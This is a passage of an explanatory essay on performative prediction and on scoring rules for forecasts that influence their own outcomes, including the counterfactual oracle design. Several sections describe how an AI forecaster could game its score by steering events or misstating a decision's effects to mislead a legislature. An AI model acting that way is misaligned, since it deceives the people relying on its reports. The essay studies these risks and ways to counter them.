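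Westwood and colleagues replied that intentions are a poor test, because 93% of people in their own survey said they would vote whatever forecast they saw. An effect appeared only when voting cost money. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the argument in *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). Gelman found that both research teams agreed that probabilities lead people to overestimate the margin. Gelman thought Urminsky and Shen's null result on voting was too noisy to be informative, and was undecided on whether forecasts can swing an election.

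Evidence from real elections is also mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study that found turnout was 12 percentage points lower in French overseas territories that voted after the release of exit polls. But an exit poll, unlike a forecast, comes close to revealing the result. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) reports field experiments during the 2010 and 2014 US elections for governor, in which some voters saw polls showing a close race and others saw polls showing a wide gap. In 2010 voters changed their beliefs about how close the race was, but those beliefs didn't affect turnout. The much larger 2014 experiment also found little relationship.

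Publishing a forecast can therefore move markets quickly, but its effect on voters is uncertain and probably small. None of these studies tested employers. A restaurant owner deciding whether to hire has more money at stake than a voter and may take a forecast more seriously, so the company has to measure the effect on employers itself.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people would react to them. But in 1954 Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be correct (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*).

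For a single probability, let *q* be the published forecast and *r*(*q*) the true chance of the event once people have reacted. The forecast is correct if *r*(*q*) = *q*. Since *r*(*q*) is also a probability, it is at least *q* when *q* is 0% and at most *q* when *q* is 100%. If *r* changes without jumps, it must therefore equal *q* for some value of *q*, called a fixed point.

The relief scheme does not meet the condition. Any forecast below 25% leaves the risk at 30%, and any forecast of 25% or more cuts it to 15%. The risk jumps from above the forecast to below it without ever equaling it, so no correct forecast exists.

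Now suppose the relief grows steadily with the forecast, from nothing at 15% to the full $5 million at 30%. Between those values, the risk in percent is

*r*(*q*) = 45 − *q*

Setting this equal to *q* gives 22.5%. The company publishes 22.5%, the state pays half the relief, and the risk is 22.5%.

The 1954 proofs showed that such a forecast exists but didn't give an efficient way to find it. Repeatedly replacing the published forecast with the risk it produces doesn't work here. A forecast of 30% produces a risk of 15%, and a forecast of 15% produces a risk of 30%, so the forecast would alternate between the two forever. The company can find 22.5% directly only because it knows how much relief the state will pay and how well the relief works.

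There may also be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. In their formula, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct once published. If the newspaper kept revising its forecast to match the risk created by its last one, a first forecast of 55% would drift down to 10%, and a first forecast of 65% would drift up to 90%. An honest newspaper could therefore make a bank run likely by starting 10 points higher.

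### Stable forecasts and the best-scoring forecast

Perdomo and colleagues turned these ideas into a general theory of prediction. Let *θ* stand for the settings of a forecasting model, and let *D*(*θ*) be the pattern of outcomes that follows when people use that model. The loss ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) measures how badly the model predicts an outcome *Z*, and E means the average. They define two kinds of good model:

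- Optimal: *θ*ₒ is the *θ* that minimizes E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)] when *Z* comes from *D*(*θ*).
- Stable: *θ*ₛ is the *θ* that minimizes E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)] when *Z* comes from *D*(*θ*ₛ).

An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the outcomes that its own use produces. A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the outcomes that its use produces, so its developers would have no reason to change it after seeing those outcomes.

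For a single probability and the Brier score, a stable forecast is simply a correct one, with *q* = *r*(*q*). The optimal forecast minimizes the expected score, which is

*r*(*q*)(1 − *r*(*q*)) + (*q* − *r*(*q*))²

Under the sliding scale of relief, the two are different.

| Published forecast | Relief paid | True risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | None | 30% | 0.23 |
| 22.5% | Half | 22.5% | 0.17 |
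| 30% | All | 15% | 0.15 |

The stable forecast is 22.5%, but a forecast of 30% scores best, even though the true risk is then 15%. The relief makes the fall unlikely, and unlikely events are easier to predict. This improves the score by more than the 15-point error reduces it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes change only slightly when the model does. They also found conditions under which stable and optimal models are close together. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers often aim for stability as a stand-in for optimality because stability is easier to reach and check.

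Without such conditions, a stable forecast can be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model. The bank forecasts show a milder version. The newspaper's forecast of 60% would be correct, but its expected Brier score would be 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from guessing 50%. A forecast of 10% would also be correct, with an expected score of 0.09.

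Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that a forecaster who can randomize can still make calibrated forecasts when the response to them jumps. With the 25% trigger, the company could publish 24.9% two-thirds of the time and 25% one-third of the time. The fall would happen about 25% of the time overall, matching the forecasts. But a reader who separated the two forecasts would find that the fall followed 30% of the 24.9% forecasts and 15% of the 25% forecasts. The company would also be deciding at random whether to award $5 million. Perdomo warns that such forecasts can pass demanding calibration tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

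*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a form of stability is possible without assumptions about how people respond to forecasts, but leaves open when stable forecasts are also good ones. A well-calibrated record of public forecasts therefore doesn't show that publishing them did no harm.

### Rewarding accuracy can reward steering

Strictly proper scoring rules are meant to make forecasters honest, but they do this only if a forecast can't affect the outcome. If it does, forecasters can get a better score by making events easier to predict. When several forecasts would be correct once published, the one closest to 0% or 100% has the best expected score.

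The forecaster may score better still with a false forecast. In the bank example, forecasting that a run is certain would make it about 95% likely, for an expected Brier score of 0.05, which is better than the 0.09 for either honest forecast (10% or 90%). Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never correct. In simulations with five possible outcomes, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

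A model trained only on past events could not have improved its score by influencing them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes how an incentive to influence events could still arise. The model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, then do the same when its forecasts affect the outcome. Selection could have the same effect without any such reasoning inside the model. If the company keeps whichever release scores best on live questions, it may favor releases whose errors happen to push events in a predictable direction. These risks are theoretical, and the experiments behind them are toy simulations.

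Publishing one forecast for each possible decision doesn't remove the forecaster's incentive to lie. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a forecaster can lie about a decision's effects to prevent it, because the forecast is never scored if the decision isn't made.

Suppose the $5 million package would only cut the risk from 30% to 25%, saving an expected $2 million. Honest forecasts of the risk with and without relief would lead the legislature to reject the package, and the company's expected Brier score would be 0.21. If the company instead claims that the risk without relief is 40%, the package appears to save $6 million. The legislature pays, the risk falls to 25%, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The state has wasted money, and the company's record contains only an accurate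 forecast of 25%.

### Scoring rules that remove the incentive

Oesterheld and colleagues designed scoring rules for yes-or-no questions that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a correct one as desired, provided the forecast's influence is limited. The rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. In their example, a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. They also prove that any rule with this property must have similarly uneven rewards, and that no such rule exists for questions with three or more outcomes, such as whether employment will rise, fall slightly or fall sharply. If several forecasts are correct, the rule favors either the highest or the lowest, so the forecaster would still prefer one future over another.

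*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simpler class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts. Boeken and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of how hard the outcome was to predict, which leaves only the forecaster's error. To estimate that difficulty, the scorer needs at least two outcomes for each decision, and in practice many more, but the wage question has only one.

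Hudson's proposal suits the dispute better. It scores each forecaster by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. If the company tricks the legislature into paying for relief, the outcome becomes easier for every forecaster to predict, so the company gains no advantage over its rivals. Hudson proves that with this scoring and suitable rules for choosing between the forecasts, the legislature would get the option it prefers. The main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but no forecaster of restaurant jobs does. If the legislature already consults three companies, it could still use the method with little extra work, since it only has to compare their scores.

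### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke design an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, so that it gains nothing from its readers' reactions. Each time the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer. Usually people do, and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Because the oracle can earn a reward only for hidden answers, it does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

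A forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it is often the wrong one to publish. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, a company earned its basic profit. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of its basic profit plus 60% of the prediction. A company with a basic profit of 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6, and only a published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

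In the wage dispute, the oracle would answer 30%, the risk if the state doesn't react. A legislature needs that number when it decides whether to pay for relief. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about warnings in general, since people who ask about a future risk want to act on the answer so that it doesn't come true. It also proposes a version in which the answer is hidden only within the system's own planning, so nobody has to withhold a real answer.

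Armstrong and O'Rourke's design also fails if people ask someone else whenever the answer is hidden. If the legislature would rely on two other companies' forecasts when the oracle's answer is hidden, and pay the relief anyway, the oracle should answer 15%. To prevent this, all three companies would have to hide their forecasts at the same time.

### What the publisher can do

The company can publish two forecasts, a 30% risk if the state pays no relief and a 15% risk if it pays in full. Both can be correct whatever the legislature decides. The legislature can then keep its 25% trigger and apply it to the no-relief forecast, which the payment doesn't change. The company should register both forecasts before the legislature decides, because the original record doesn't mention relief. It should score only the forecast whose condition came true, so that a warning that the state acted on doesn't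 count as a miss.

The drawback is that nobody can test the 30% once the state pays, which leaves room for the false claims that Boeken and colleagues describe. The company can partly make up for this with results from states that faced similar risks and paid nothing. The two forecasts also have to account for every way they affect jobs. If owners who read "30%" hire fewer people, the risk without relief might be 33%, and a forecast that accounts only for relief would leave out this increase. Journalists may also quote the 30% alone, as they did with the Ebola estimate.

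**State the assumed response.** If the legislature uses the sliding scale, the company can publish 22.5% and explain that it assumes half the relief and a proportional cut in risk. The forecast then needs no conditions, so it is easier to quote and score. But its accuracy depends on how well the company understands the relief's effect. If full relief would cut the risk only to 20%, publishing 22.5% would lead to a true risk of 25%, and the correct forecast would have been 24%. Both camps can inspect and dispute the assumption. The figure may also confuse readers, because it is neither the risk without relief nor the risk with full relief.

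**Widening the trigger** into any sliding scale avoids the jump that leaves the company without a correct forecast, and a wider scale makes the correct forecast easier to find. If relief rises from nothing at 10% to the full amount at 40%, repeatedly publishing the last result as the new forecast moves it from 30% to 20%, 25% and 22.5%, and it eventually settles at 23.3%.

The drawback is weaker relief. At a forecast of 22.5% on the narrower scale, the state spends $2.5 million to save an expected $3 million. With full relief, it would have spent $5 million to save an expected $6 million, for twice the net gain.

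The company can choose some forecasts at random, seal them as it does registered forecasts, and open them only after the outcome. Because nobody reacts to the sealed forecasts, they test the company's accuracy fairly, and comparing their outcomes with those of the published forecasts shows the effect of publication. If publication cuts the risk from 30% to 15%, detecting that would take about 120 sealed and 120 published forecasts, so the company would need to work with hundreds of counties or industries over several years.

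Sealing a useful warning harms the people it would have protected. If 120 places each face a 30% risk of a fall in employment, and publishing a forecast would halve that risk, sealing the forecasts would lead to falls in about 18 more places. The company should therefore seal only forecasts that nobody is likely to use to prevent harm, such as next month's restaurant jobs in a state with no bill and no relief scheme. The company can use those forecasts to learn whether owners react to a published number, but not how a legislature would react.

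**A forecaster can shorten the horizon.** Boeken and colleagues mention that some Covid-19 forecasters predicted only a short time ahead, when new public health measures would not yet have had much effect. The company could likewise forecast restaurant employment a month ahead, and the results would be a fair test of its skill. But these forecasts would come too late for a legislature that has to set aside relief money before January 2028.
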